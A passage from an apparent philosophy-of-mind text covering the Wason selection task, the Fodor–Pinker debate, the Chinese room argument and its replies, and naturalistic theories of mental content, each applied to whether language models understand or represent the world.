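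Another experiment used numbers and letters, and every version had the same rule: if the front of a card shows a 6, the back shows an E. In the easiest version, a machine has been printing some cards with a 6 and an A by mistake, and a man claims to have repaired it. Of the 21 students who read this version, 57% answered correctly, compared with 5% when the story neither made the exception important nor described it clearly. When the story did only one of these things, 38% answered correctly. The other two experiments had similar results, with 78% against 26% and 65% against 16%.

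Sperber and colleagues explain the beer rule in the same way. A police officer is interested in a child with a beer but not in an adult with one. They also point out that Cosmides's task differs logically from Wason's. In hers, people take the rule as given and look for cheats, while in his they test whether the rule is true.

These experiments show that people can do well without a cheat detector, though not that they lack one. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* reports that 65–85% of people succeed when breaking the rule would be cheating, compared with 25% or less for most other rules. Cosmides and her colleagues also found that people don't look for violations of an exchange rule that would be accidental or wouldn't benefit the violator. This fits a cheat detector well, but accidental violations may also be less relevant. Sperber and Girotto, in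 *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, reply that how people understand the rule tends to determine their answers. If so, high scores on the task are weak evidence for any specialised reasoning mechanism.

### Fodor's objection and Pinker's reply

Fodor attacked Pinker's account in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). His main objection was that rules working on the shapes of symbols could not explain *abduction*, or reasoning to the best explanation, as when the detective accounts for the mud on the carpet. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* lists relevance, simplicity, strength and centrality among the properties of whole sets of beliefs that cause this problem. In Fodor's example, learning that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. A Mentalese sentence about the wind would have the same shape in both cases, so a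 process that responded only to that shape could not determine how much the news mattered.

Modules would make the problem easier, since each would have to consider only a small amount of information. But Fodor argued that the mind would first have to send each problem to the right module. A cheat detector is no use until the mind has recognised that two people are making an exchange, and almost any knowledge might help it to recognise one. He thought rules of thumb faced the same difficulty. An investor might decide whether to buy potato futures by following Jones's advice, but whether to trust Jones depends on the investor's other beliefs about Jones and the market.

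Pinker replied that Fodor overestimated human reasoning. Fodor's most impressive examples came from the history of science, in which thousands of people corrected one another's mistakes over centuries. Individuals often invest on the advice of a confident salesman or a brother-in-law and lose their money, as many did in the dot-com bubble. Simple cues could often be enough to find the right module, since people who watch dots moving on a screen automatically see some of them as helping or hurting others. Specialised knowledge could also rule out most irrelevant questions. Someone wondering how a rock will bounce considers its size and shape but not whether it has opinions.

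Pinker also argued that local computations can settle a global question. His example was a network that interprets a line drawing of a cube, which people can see in two ways, with different corners in front. Each unit stands for a possible interpretation of one part, such as corner A being closer than corner B. Units strengthen each other if their interpretations are compatible and weaken each other if they are not. After many of these local interactions, the network settles on one consistent cube, although no unit processes the whole drawing. He suggested that a network of beliefs could settle in a similar way.

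Pinker was right that local steps need not produce a purely local result. But a drawing of a cube has only a few parts, and Fodor was asking how a mind could do the same with everything a person knows. Pinker admitted that the existing models had many shortcomings and might all fail.

### What trained networks add

Fodor wrote that nobody had the slightest idea what sort of system could perform abduction. A modern language model can explain why calm weather matters to someone sailing to Chicago but not to someone driving there, although no engineer gave it a rule about wind. Most such models use *attention*, which combines information from each token with information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. The same words about the weather can therefore have different effects depending on the plan described before them. The network's general knowledge is spread across its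 connections, so it doesn't have to search through a list of beliefs.

This is strong evidence against the view that computation can't judge relevance in everyday situations, especially since an ordinary computer runs the network in small local steps. It is weaker evidence against Fodor's narrower claim about rules that operate on the shapes of Mentalese sentences, because the network may not work that way. The models also learned from text in which people had already worked out what was relevant to what. And Fodor wanted to explain how relevant information is picked out, while engineers can train a network to do this without understanding how it does so.

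The models also weaken Cosmides's case against general-purpose learning. A single training method can produce a network that writes code, translates and gives advice about food. But engineers gave the network a clear measure of error (how badly it predicted the next token) and far more words than any child hears. Our ancestors had neither, so human minds may still depend on specialised mechanisms.

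Training can produce specialised parts too. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described *induction heads*, small components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", they help the model continue with "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Mrs". In the same year, Kevin Wang and colleagues found 26 components in a small model, GPT-2, that together help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers disabled the components that copy the name, others partly took over. These components are modules in Pinker's loose sense at most, since they pass information through a channel shared with the rest of the network.

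Some engineers also divide part of a model into separate subnetworks, called *experts*, and add a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so nobody has to decide in advance what is relevant to each expert, even though the arrangement resembles the one Fodor thought impossible to explain. The experts need not specialise by topic, as human experts do. In 2024, researchers at Mistral AI found no obvious specialisation of this kind in the company's Mixtral model, though the router did respond to some features of syntax.

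### Where wants come from

Pinker treats motives as feedback mechanisms. Each one registers a difference between the current state and a goal state, and sets off actions that reduce it. Hunger, fear and the desire for status have different triggers, and different things satisfy them, but the same knowledge can serve all three. A woman who knows her town well can use that knowledge to find lunch, avoid a dangerous dog or get to a party where she hopes to impress people, but it does not determine which of these she wants to do.

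A motive can also outlast its usefulness. A taste for rich food helped our ancestors when food was scarce. People with plenty to eat still have it, and it leads many of them to eat badly.

If problem-solving and wanting depend on separate mechanisms, a machine could be very good at solving problems without wanting anything. Training or a designer might still give a machine drives, so some people are wrong to infer that machines will have none because they did not evolve.

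The separation is less clear in Cosmides's theory. Her cheat detector works on costs and benefits, so it can't operate unless something is good or bad for someone. But the students in her experiments only had to represent what the people in the story wanted. They could find the possible cheats without wanting any cassava root themselves, so their success doesn't show that understanding a bargain requires having wants of one's own.

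## The Chinese room argument

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could also answer such questions correctly, because they stored a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

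In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) set out to refute "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that the program explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Philosophers still disagree about whether his argument works.

### The room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. The second batch comes with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and the third comes with more rules, specifying which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol purely by its shape. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a script, the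 second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program, and the symbols he hands back the answers.

They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Suppose the programmers become so good at writing rules, and Searle so good at following them, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. To someone outside, his answers in the two languages now seem equally good. But he knows the English stories are about hamburgers, and he has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. If this doesn't make him understand Chinese, he concludes, it doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either. The details of Schank's programs don't matter, because Searle could follow any other rules without learning what the symbols meant.

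In 1984 he put the argument into premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they deal with symbols only according to their form.
2. Minds have semantic content, meaning that their states are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

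The Chinese room argument is meant to show that syntax is not enough for semantics. The device that stored P→Q is a simpler example, since its symbols could equally be about a flood or a fever. Desires also have content, so if Searle is right, running a program is not enough to have a goal either.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often assume. He thought machines could think, because brains are machines that do. He denied only that anything could think solely because it was running the right program. A computer might still understand Chinese if it had something besides the program.

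### The systems reply

Many of Searle's critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. On this view he is like a computer's central processor, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. In 1948 Turing described a similar arrangement, in which a person carries out a chess program by hand. The person might write "N-KB3" without knowing that it stands for a knight's move, or that chess exists, but it would still be natural to say that something in the room was playing chess.

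Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, but he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle argues that the system can't understand Chinese if the man doesn't, because it is now just a part of him. He also thinks the systems reply would make understanding far too common. Someone could describe a stomach as taking in information, processing it and putting out more information, but nobody thinks a stomach understands anything.

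The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that what is true of the man need not be true of the system. This holds even if the man memorises the rules, because a part of someone can do things that the person can't. In Copeland's example, parts of a cricketer's brain solve difficult equations to catch a ball, although the cricketer may be unable to solve them. In the same way, something in the man's head might understand Chinese although he doesn't.

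David Cole makes this idea more plausible by asking what the Chinese conversation would be like. People outside might ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers would not be Searle's. If the program also handled Korean, the Korean answers might express different memories and opinions, and include a claim not to know Chinese. Cole concludes that if running the program creates understanding, the understanding belongs to a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. Philosophers call this the *virtual mind reply*.

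Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question by insisting without argument that the system understands. This is fair against anyone who uses the reply to prove that the room understands Chinese. But Searle claimed to have shown that no program could be enough for understanding, and he can't show that by pointing out that the man is unaware of understanding Chinese. Someone who finds it incredible that the man's head could hold a second mind can still side with Searle, but this is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof.

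### The robot reply

The man in the room has never had a chance to connect the Chinese symbol for a hamburger with a hamburger. Other critics therefore suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. It could then see hamburgers, pick them up, and learn what words mean partly as a child does.

Searle replies that adding a robot body gives up strong AI, since the program is no longer supposed to be enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot, in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its arms, but he doesn't know this. The camera has only given him more symbols to process. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot, and he doesn't intend to move its arms.

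Fodor agreed that running a program was not enough for having beliefs, but he defended the robot reply. He thought Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link between its symbols and the world, which leaves open whether another sort would be right. It is also unclear why the man's ignorance should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while the man inside follows his rules. The man would not be guilty of anything, because the destruction is not his act.

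Searle's conclusion and the robot reply could both be true. A program and its connections to the world might together produce understanding, even if neither could do so alone. But Fodor, who defended the reply, admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones, so this possibility still needs a theory to support it.

### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose that instead of using a script about restaurants, the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. She understands the story, so it seems arbitrary to deny that a machine working in the same way understands it too.

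Searle replaces the electronics with water pipes. The man follows his rules for opening and closing valves, and each connection between the pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between two neurons. The Chinese answers eventually come out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone claims that the two together do, Searle replies that the man could again run the whole system in his imagination and still not understand Chinese. He argues that the program simulates the pattern of neuron firings but leaves out the neurons' power to produce understanding.

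In this version the man only operates the valves, so what he knows hardly matters. The example relies instead on the intuition that plumbing can't understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland showed how such an intuition could go wrong. James Clerk Maxwell's theory implies that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and that a moving magnet produces such waves. Waving a magnet in a dark room produces waves that oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see, so someone who tries it may wrongly decide that Maxwell was mistaken. Pinker thinks that Searle similarly slowed down computation until people no longer recognised it as understanding. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but physicists had independent evidence for Maxwell's theory, and nobody has comparable evidence that the right computation produces understanding.

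Searle rightly warns that a simulation need not have every property of the thing it simulates, but Copeland accuses him of ignoring this warning. If a man simulates a neural network and doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network itself doesn't understand Chinese.

Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing the cells of someone's brain with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view would eventually stop meaning anything by the words. Searle does not have to say exactly when this would happen, since the loss could be gradual. It is harder for him to explain how someone could lose all understanding of language yet keep reporting that nothing had changed.

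### The other-minds reply and Block's machine

People judge whether others understand by what they say and do, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a computer that passes the same tests. Searle answers that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. Behaviour is evidence of understanding, but it can mislead. He agrees that it would be reasonable to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but only until someone discovered that a program accounted for its behaviour.

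Natural selection could have favoured understanding even if a creature without it could behave in exactly the same way. Some critics deny this, and so think the Chinese room argument makes the evolution of understanding a mystery. But feathers evolved in birds and help them fly, although aeroplanes fly without them. Understanding might likewise be the means by which brains came to produce intelligent behaviour, even if a machine could produce it by other means.

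In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that supports Searle's point without relying on the room. Turing had proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a typed conversation, which is now called the Turing test. Block observed that in a conversation of limited length, there are only finitely many sensible things to type. In principle, programmers could write a good reply to every possible opening remark, then to every possible response to those replies, and so on to the end of the conversation. The machine would store all this in a table. After each remark, it would look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply.

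Block's machine would pass the Turing test, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. Good conversation is therefore not enough to show that a system understands, because understanding also depends on how the system produces its answers. Functionalists can accept this, since they reject behaviourism too.

No one could build Block's machine. Suppose a person had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. The machine's table of replies would need 1,000 entries for the first turn, a million for the second and 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, for the thirtieth. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable connections therefore can't be storing a reply to every conversation it might have. It may have memorised the answers to some well-known puzzles, but it must usually produce its replies in some other way. That process might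 amount to understanding, or it might be a large collection of shortcuts that fail in unusual cases. Block's example gives us a reason to examine how the model produces its replies, but not to assume that it understands nothing.

### A program that is running

A program printed on paper does nothing, and Searle's critics agree that it has no mind. But when a computer runs the program, voltages cause other voltages to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parody that Chalmers uses to make this point: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because someone who follows a recipe mixes and bakes real ingredients. Similarly, even if a program is only syntax, the machine running it has causal powers that syntax lacks.

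Searle had already considered these powers. He pointed out that the same program can run on very different materials, and that Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to make a computer from a roll of toilet paper and some small stones. If silicon has a power that stones lack, running the program doesn't guarantee that power. Chalmers must therefore say that the powers needed for understanding come from causal organisation, which the silicon and the stones would share. His parody doesn't establish this, since a baker who followed the recipe with sand instead of flour would reproduce much of the recipe's organisation without getting a cake. But it does show that Searle can't infer what a running computer lacks from what a program on paper lacks.

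### Simulation, duplication and the powers of the brain

Searle thinks it is a mistake to expect a simulation of understanding to understand, just as it would be to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. A simulation needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns the inputs into the outputs, whereas duplicating a process requires reproducing the causes that give it its effects.

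Some simulations also duplicate what they simulate. A program that simulates a clock on a phone screen tells the time as well as a clock with gears. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of X is itself an X when being an X depends only on functional organisation. Being wet depends on water, so a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding is more like wetness or timekeeping, and examples of fires and storms can't settle this.

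Searle considers intentionality a biological phenomenon, like photosynthesis or milk production. He holds that brains cause it because of their particular chemistry and structure, and that anything else that has it must have equivalent causal powers. He allows that Martians made of different materials might have minds, and so might an artificial nervous system similar enough to ours. In his view, which other materials could produce intentionality is an empirical question.

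The main weakness of Searle's view is that he doesn't say which of the brain's powers produce understanding. A chemist can test whether an artificial leaf makes sugar, but there is no such test for understanding if behaviour doesn't count. Pinker attributes these powers to the way neurons are connected to process information, and a computer could have those. Searle may be right that computers lack the necessary powers, but his main reason for thinking so is the Chinese room itself.

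### What the thinker would be

Supporters of the systems reply claim that "the system" understands, but that phrase could refer to almost anything. In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson (2019) argues that if there is thought in a computer, something must be thinking it, and that philosophers have hardly asked what that thing would be.

The obvious candidate for the thinker is the hardware. If so, a computer that ran an intelligent program for an hour would be intelligent only for that hour. Erasing the program would stop the thinker from thinking but would not destroy it. If someone moved all the data to another computer, the thinker would stay behind, and the second machine would falsely remember having been the first. Many people find this hard to accept because they think a person goes wherever their memories and personality go. The view is especially awkward to apply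 to chatbots, since different machines may handle successive messages in one conversation.

The program is a worse candidate for the thinker. A program is a sequence of instructions, which exists even if nobody ever runs it. It can also run on two computers at once. If one of the resulting thinkers were happy and the other were not, and the program were the thinker in both cases, the same program would be both happy and not happy.

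A running process avoids these problems, since each run is a separate event and can change as it goes along. But a process is something that a material thing *does*. Olson thinks that saying a process of thinking thinks is like saying a dance dances. Some philosophers reject any deep distinction between things and processes, and would find it less absurd to say that a process thinks.

He prefers the hardware, although it is unclear which parts of a computer would belong to the thinker. The keyboard presumably would not. If only the parts directly involved in thinking belonged, the thinker would be a web of circuits weighing an ounce or two. Seeing and remembering might also use different circuits, in which case nothing in the computer could do both.

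Many of these puzzles apply to people too. A woman's hands are parts of her even though they are not directly involved in her thinking. Philosophers disagree about where she would be if surgeons moved her brain to another body, but nobody concludes that she doesn't think. The puzzles are therefore a weak reason to deny that machines could think, though they mean that "the computer understands Chinese" is not yet a definite claim.

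### The room and language models

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room because a program that could pass the Turing test was science fiction. Language models have made this objection obsolete, and people still use the Chinese room argument. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, associates it with people who believe the models have passed the test but deny they are intelligent. *Argumento da Sala Chinesa revisitado* (2025) also revisits Searle's case against strong AI in light of ChatGPT.

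The writer Robert Wright thinks language models have refuted Searle. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he explains that a model represents a word as a long list of numbers, like a position on a map. If one axis showed how deadly an animal is and the other how fast, a tiger might be at (10, 10) and a rattlesnake at (8, 3). A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Searle's room had no such map, so Wright concludes that computers now have semantics as well as syntax. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he finds it remarkable that training produces a representation of meaning even though nobody tells the model what any word means.

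But Searle meant his argument to apply to every program, and a person could in principle run a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion connections needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, which would take more than 6,000 years at one per second. The person would never need to know that the numbers for "tiger" had anything to do with tigers. Wright must therefore claim that the map gives the model's words a meaning even though they have none for the person doing the sums, which is a form of the systems reply. He adds that some models can recognise an apple through a phone's camera, which is close to the robot reply. Searle could answer that the picture only gives the person more numbers.

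Searle and Wright may also mean different things by "understanding". By 2010 Searle was describing his argument as one about consciousness as well as intentionality. Wright asks whether a model processes information in broadly the way a brain does when a person has the experience of understanding, and sets aside whether the model has any such experience. A model could meet Wright's standard without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

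Asking a model whether it understands doesn't show whether it does. In 2024 ChatGPT generated a claim that it understood English words, and then a statement that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have written both kinds of statement many times, so a model trained on their text could produce either one whether or not it understood. Researchers can instead examine the numbers inside a model and how it uses them. But to decide whether the numbers for "tiger" are about tigers, they would also need a theory of what makes any internal state about one thing rather than another.

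## What makes an internal state be about something

A theory of aboutness must not be circular. Saying that a thought is about cows because the thinker means cows doesn't help, since meaning is what needs explaining. Many philosophers have therefore looked for *naturalistic* theories, which explain aboutness using facts that don't already involve meaning, such as causes, probabilities and a history of selection. If one of these theories is true, a machine's states have original intentionality whenever they meet its conditions, and researchers can check whether they do. The theory must also allow for states that misrepresent things.

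### Information

Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals went past, even if nobody sees them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, treats information of this kind as the raw material of minds, and defines it using conditional probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

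A fuel gauge carries the information that a car has petrol left only if the reading, combined with what the driver already knows, makes this certain. The driver's prior knowledge must not already make it certain on its own.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring certainty. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough, and a signal made it 0.91 likely that a parcel is heavy and 0.91 likely that it is fragile. If the two are independent, the probability that it is both is only 0.83. The signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also be lost in copying. If a letter makes it 0.91 likely that a battle took place, and a copy makes it 0.91 likely that the letter contained that report, the copy may make the battle only 0.83 likely. Dretske thought that information should survive accurate copying, a requirement he called the xerox principle. In *Probability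 and information*, Suppes considered it a mistake to require a probability of 1, and some later theories require only that a signal raise the probability.

The choice of definition matters for language models. People write about floods in novels, lies and mistaken forecasts, so a sentence about a flood seldom makes it certain that one happened. A model trained on text therefore gets little information about floods on Dretske's definition, but a great deal on the looser one. Researchers can detect such information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein cite probes that could predict the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama-2, a model trained on text.

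Information can't be false, so it differs from content, which can be. If a gauge sticks at half and the tank is empty, the reading doesn't carry the information that the tank is half full. Dretske proposed that a structure in the brain acquires the role of carrying certain information while a person learns, and that a belief is false when the structure later fails in that role.

### A horse on a dark night

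The simplest causal theory is that a mental state is about whatever causes it. Suppose cows usually cause a certain state in a farmer's brain, but one dark night a horse causes it. Most people would say the farmer has mistaken a horse for a cow. But on this theory the state is about all of its causes, so it is about anything that is either a cow or a horse on a dark night, and she has made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

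According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theories differ mainly in how they separate the causes that determine content from the rest. Dennis Stampe, who helped start the modern debate in 1977, gave the example of a photograph of Judy. It looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. He suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which would rule out the horse mistaken for a cow in poor light. But even in the best conditions, the pattern of light that a cow casts on the farmer's retina also causes COW, and the question "Which animal gives us milk?" might too.

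Dretske's appeal to learning has a similar difficulty. A child might learn to recognise cows in daylight, while a parent corrects mistakes. Fodor objected that if a horse had appeared on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused COW too. The child may therefore have learned to recognise cows-or-horses-on-dark-nights. We could reply that the parent wasn't trying to teach this, but then the theory would rely on the parent's intentions, which themselves have content.

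Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. On this theory, COW is about cows if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. If anything else causes COW, it does so only because cows do, and cows don't cause COW only because the other thing does.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection the thinker learned first.

Horses seen on dark nights cause the mental symbol COW only because people mistake them for cows. If cows stopped causing the symbol, horses would stop causing it too, but if people got better at recognising horses, cows would still cause it.

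The theory handles the horse well, but an electrode in the farmer's brain could cause COW whether or not cows did, which would violate the second condition. The pattern of light is also a problem, because if cows changed colour, the old pattern would still cause COW, but if the pattern stopped causing COW, cows would lose their usual way of causing it. This suggests that COW is about the pattern. Actual cows look and sound many different ways, so there may be no single connection that all the others depend on. Critics add that a horse's power to cause a chemical event in the brain would depend on a cow's only if the event already meant "cow", which would make the theory circular.

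In a language model, words take the place of the pattern of light. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes activity in the model, so a causal chain connects cats to that activity. They also point out that causal theories need to allow for indirect connections. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both.

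This is a good reply to the simplest causal theory, but it doesn't meet the condition in Fodor's. If cats disappeared tomorrow, the word "cat" in a prompt would still cause the same activity in a trained model. If the word stopped causing that activity, cats could no longer cause it. On Fodor's theory, the state therefore seems to be about the word. Defenders of the reply could point out that many words cause the same state. Researchers at Anthropic found some features of Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. But then there may again be no single connection that the others depend on, which leaves it unclear what the state is about. Fodor's theory has the same trouble with a farmer who sees a cow, so this is a weak reason to think that models are worse off than people.

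### The frog and its flies

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and it remains so even if a damaged heart can't pump. *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to the mind. On this view, a state's content depends on what it was selected or trained to indicate or bring about, and error is a kind of failure to perform this function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the selection need not happen over generations. Several philosophers also derive functions from learning.

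A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past its eyes. An internal state, R, connects the sight to the movement. A frog that snaps at a passing pellet makes a mistake if R is about flies, but not if R is about small, dark, moving things. Fodor argued that evolution can't determine which of the two R is about, because in a pond where all the small, dark, moving things are flies, a frog gets fed equally well whichever it detects.

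Defenders of teleosemantics reply that selection depends on causes. The heart's thumping accompanied its pumping but didn't help anyone survive. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got their meals by responding to small, dark, moving things, and the meals helped because they were nutritious. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses R. R helped ancestral frogs feed themselves only when there was food in front of them, so on Millikan's view R is about frog food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces R. That system can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have favoured it for doing so, and on her theory R is about something small, dark and moving.

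Neander also explains why R isn't about the light in the frog's eye. The visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the moving object, and not the other way round. Both theories allow for error. Responding to the pellet is an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Both theories count it as an error when a frog with brain damage tries to eat an experimenter's hand.

David Papineau starts with desires. He holds that a desire is about the effect for which selection favoured it. If someone goes to the fridge because they want food, the belief that guides them is about whatever must be true for the action to satisfy the desire, namely that there is food in the fridge. A robot could have a similar state if training had kept that state because it brought about some effect. But people can want things that nobody has wanted before, such as to dance round a magnolia tree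 wearing carrots for horns. Selection cannot have favoured this desire, so Papineau must allow that people can build new desires out of concepts they already have.

Papineau doesn't think R needs a precise content, because a frog lacks separate beliefs and desires. That may be true of frogs, but the same difficulty arises for human thoughts. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the problem as a leading reason to think the whole naturalistic project might fail. The philosopher Frances Egan concluded, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out fine-grained, determinate content. A language model therefore doesn't need a perfectly precise content to be in the same position as an animal.

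### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a replica of himself that comes into existence by chance. In the usual version, lightning strikes a swamp and its molecules happen to form an exact copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks about philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs or desires. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* cites an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalism, in which this implication was the main reason given for rejecting teleosemantics.

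Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. He argued that we would be wrong to call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to measure fuel and so it hasn't failed to do anything. He thought our intuition that Swampman has thoughts was mistaken in the same way. Others compare intentionality with water. A liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water wouldn't be water if it weren't H₂O, and Swampman's states could similarly resemble thoughts without being thoughts.

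These replies are harder to accept if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that experience is already about something. Dretske avoided this difficulty by denying that Swampman would be conscious, but many people will find that at least as hard to believe.

Copying a model's file doesn't produce aSwampman, because the copy's connections get their values from the original's training. But if a random-number generator happened to produce all the same values, which is very unlikely, the resulting network would be a Swampman. It would give exactly the same replies as the trained model, but teleosemantics implies that its states would be about nothing. So if teleosemantics is true, no test of a network's present abilities can prove that it has representations. Researchers would also have to know how it acquired those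 abilities.

### Maps inside a network

A map represents a town partly because the distances between its symbols match the distances between the buildings. *Structural correspondence* theories say that mental representation similarly requires a way to pair internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The relations needn't be of the same kind. In a rat's brain, for example, each *place cell* is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections, so connection strength corresponds to closeness in space.

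Correspondences are very easy to find, much as Putnam could find labels under which a rock runs a program. Nicholas Shea and others therefore require that the system use the correspondence in a way that explains its success. Some models of route planning propose that a rat does this when it follows strong connections between place cells to find the shortest way to food. If so, a more accurate internal map would give the rat better routes.

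*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this requirement to language models. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had measured the activity that colour words caused in three models trained on text, and compared it with a standard map of how colours look. Words for similar colours tended to cause similar activity. The match was modest, but closer than chance was likely to produce.

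Williams warns that this isn't enough to show that the models represent colours. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the models' activity might match patterns in the text, and match the colours only because the text does. If those patterns explain the models' success, we don't need the colours to explain it. He still takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the real world. To settle this, researchers would have to show that a model does better at some task *because* its internal map matches the colours themselves.

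### Five conditions for a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from these theories and argue that language models meet them all: the models' internal states carry information about the world, cause their behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Probes support the claim that the states carry information, but a probe might find information that the model doesn't use. A powerful enough probe could even compute a fact about the world on its own from a record of the input.

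Researchers test whether a state affects behaviour by changing it and observing the result. For example, after "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing a supposed representation of the plural to the singular makes "apple" more likely, the model was probably using that representation. Such experiments have succeeded with grammatical number, some facts, and the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. They are strong evidence that some states cause behaviour, but they don't establish what those states are about.

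The evidence that models reason in familiar ways is more mixed. People decide whether something is a mop mostly by its shape and how someone uses it, and less by what its maker intended. Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick found that GPT-4's answers followed a similar pattern, but they were cautious about concluding that it reasoned about causes, since they had studied only its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study in which models that had learned that A is B failed to recognise that B is A, though anyone who really believed the first would normally accept the second.

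For structure, they cite an experiment in which Roma Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with words for where the 1 was. After examples involving only north and east, the model could describe positions to the south and west. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the whole system of directions. This partly meets Williams's demand, because the model used relations between directions to succeed at a new task. But the grids were text, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could connect "north" to a direction outside the text.

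Goldstein and Levinstein accept that these conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them a little, but they think language models meet them much more fully. This seems right for causal efficacy and structure. Their argument about selection needs more scrutiny, because a network can learn a great deal about the world without any of its states having the function of representing it.

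### What training selects for

Evolution relies on random mutations, whereas a training algorithm calculates which changes will reduce a network's error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes determine what counts as working properly. Training also adjusts a single network instead of letting many networks compete and reproduce. A strict definition of selection might exclude this, but Justin Garson has argued that a process can count as selection if it keeps some things and discards others, even if nothing reproduces.

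Engineers choose a network's training objective, but that doesn't by itself make the network's functions derive from their purposes, the way a thermostat's do. People also choose which dogs to breed, and a bloodhound's perception of a scent is still its own. When the vending machine went to Panama, what counted as a mistake changed because its new owners wanted different coins. A trained network, by contrast, keeps the same history whoever buys it, so on a teleosemantic theory its states keep their content.

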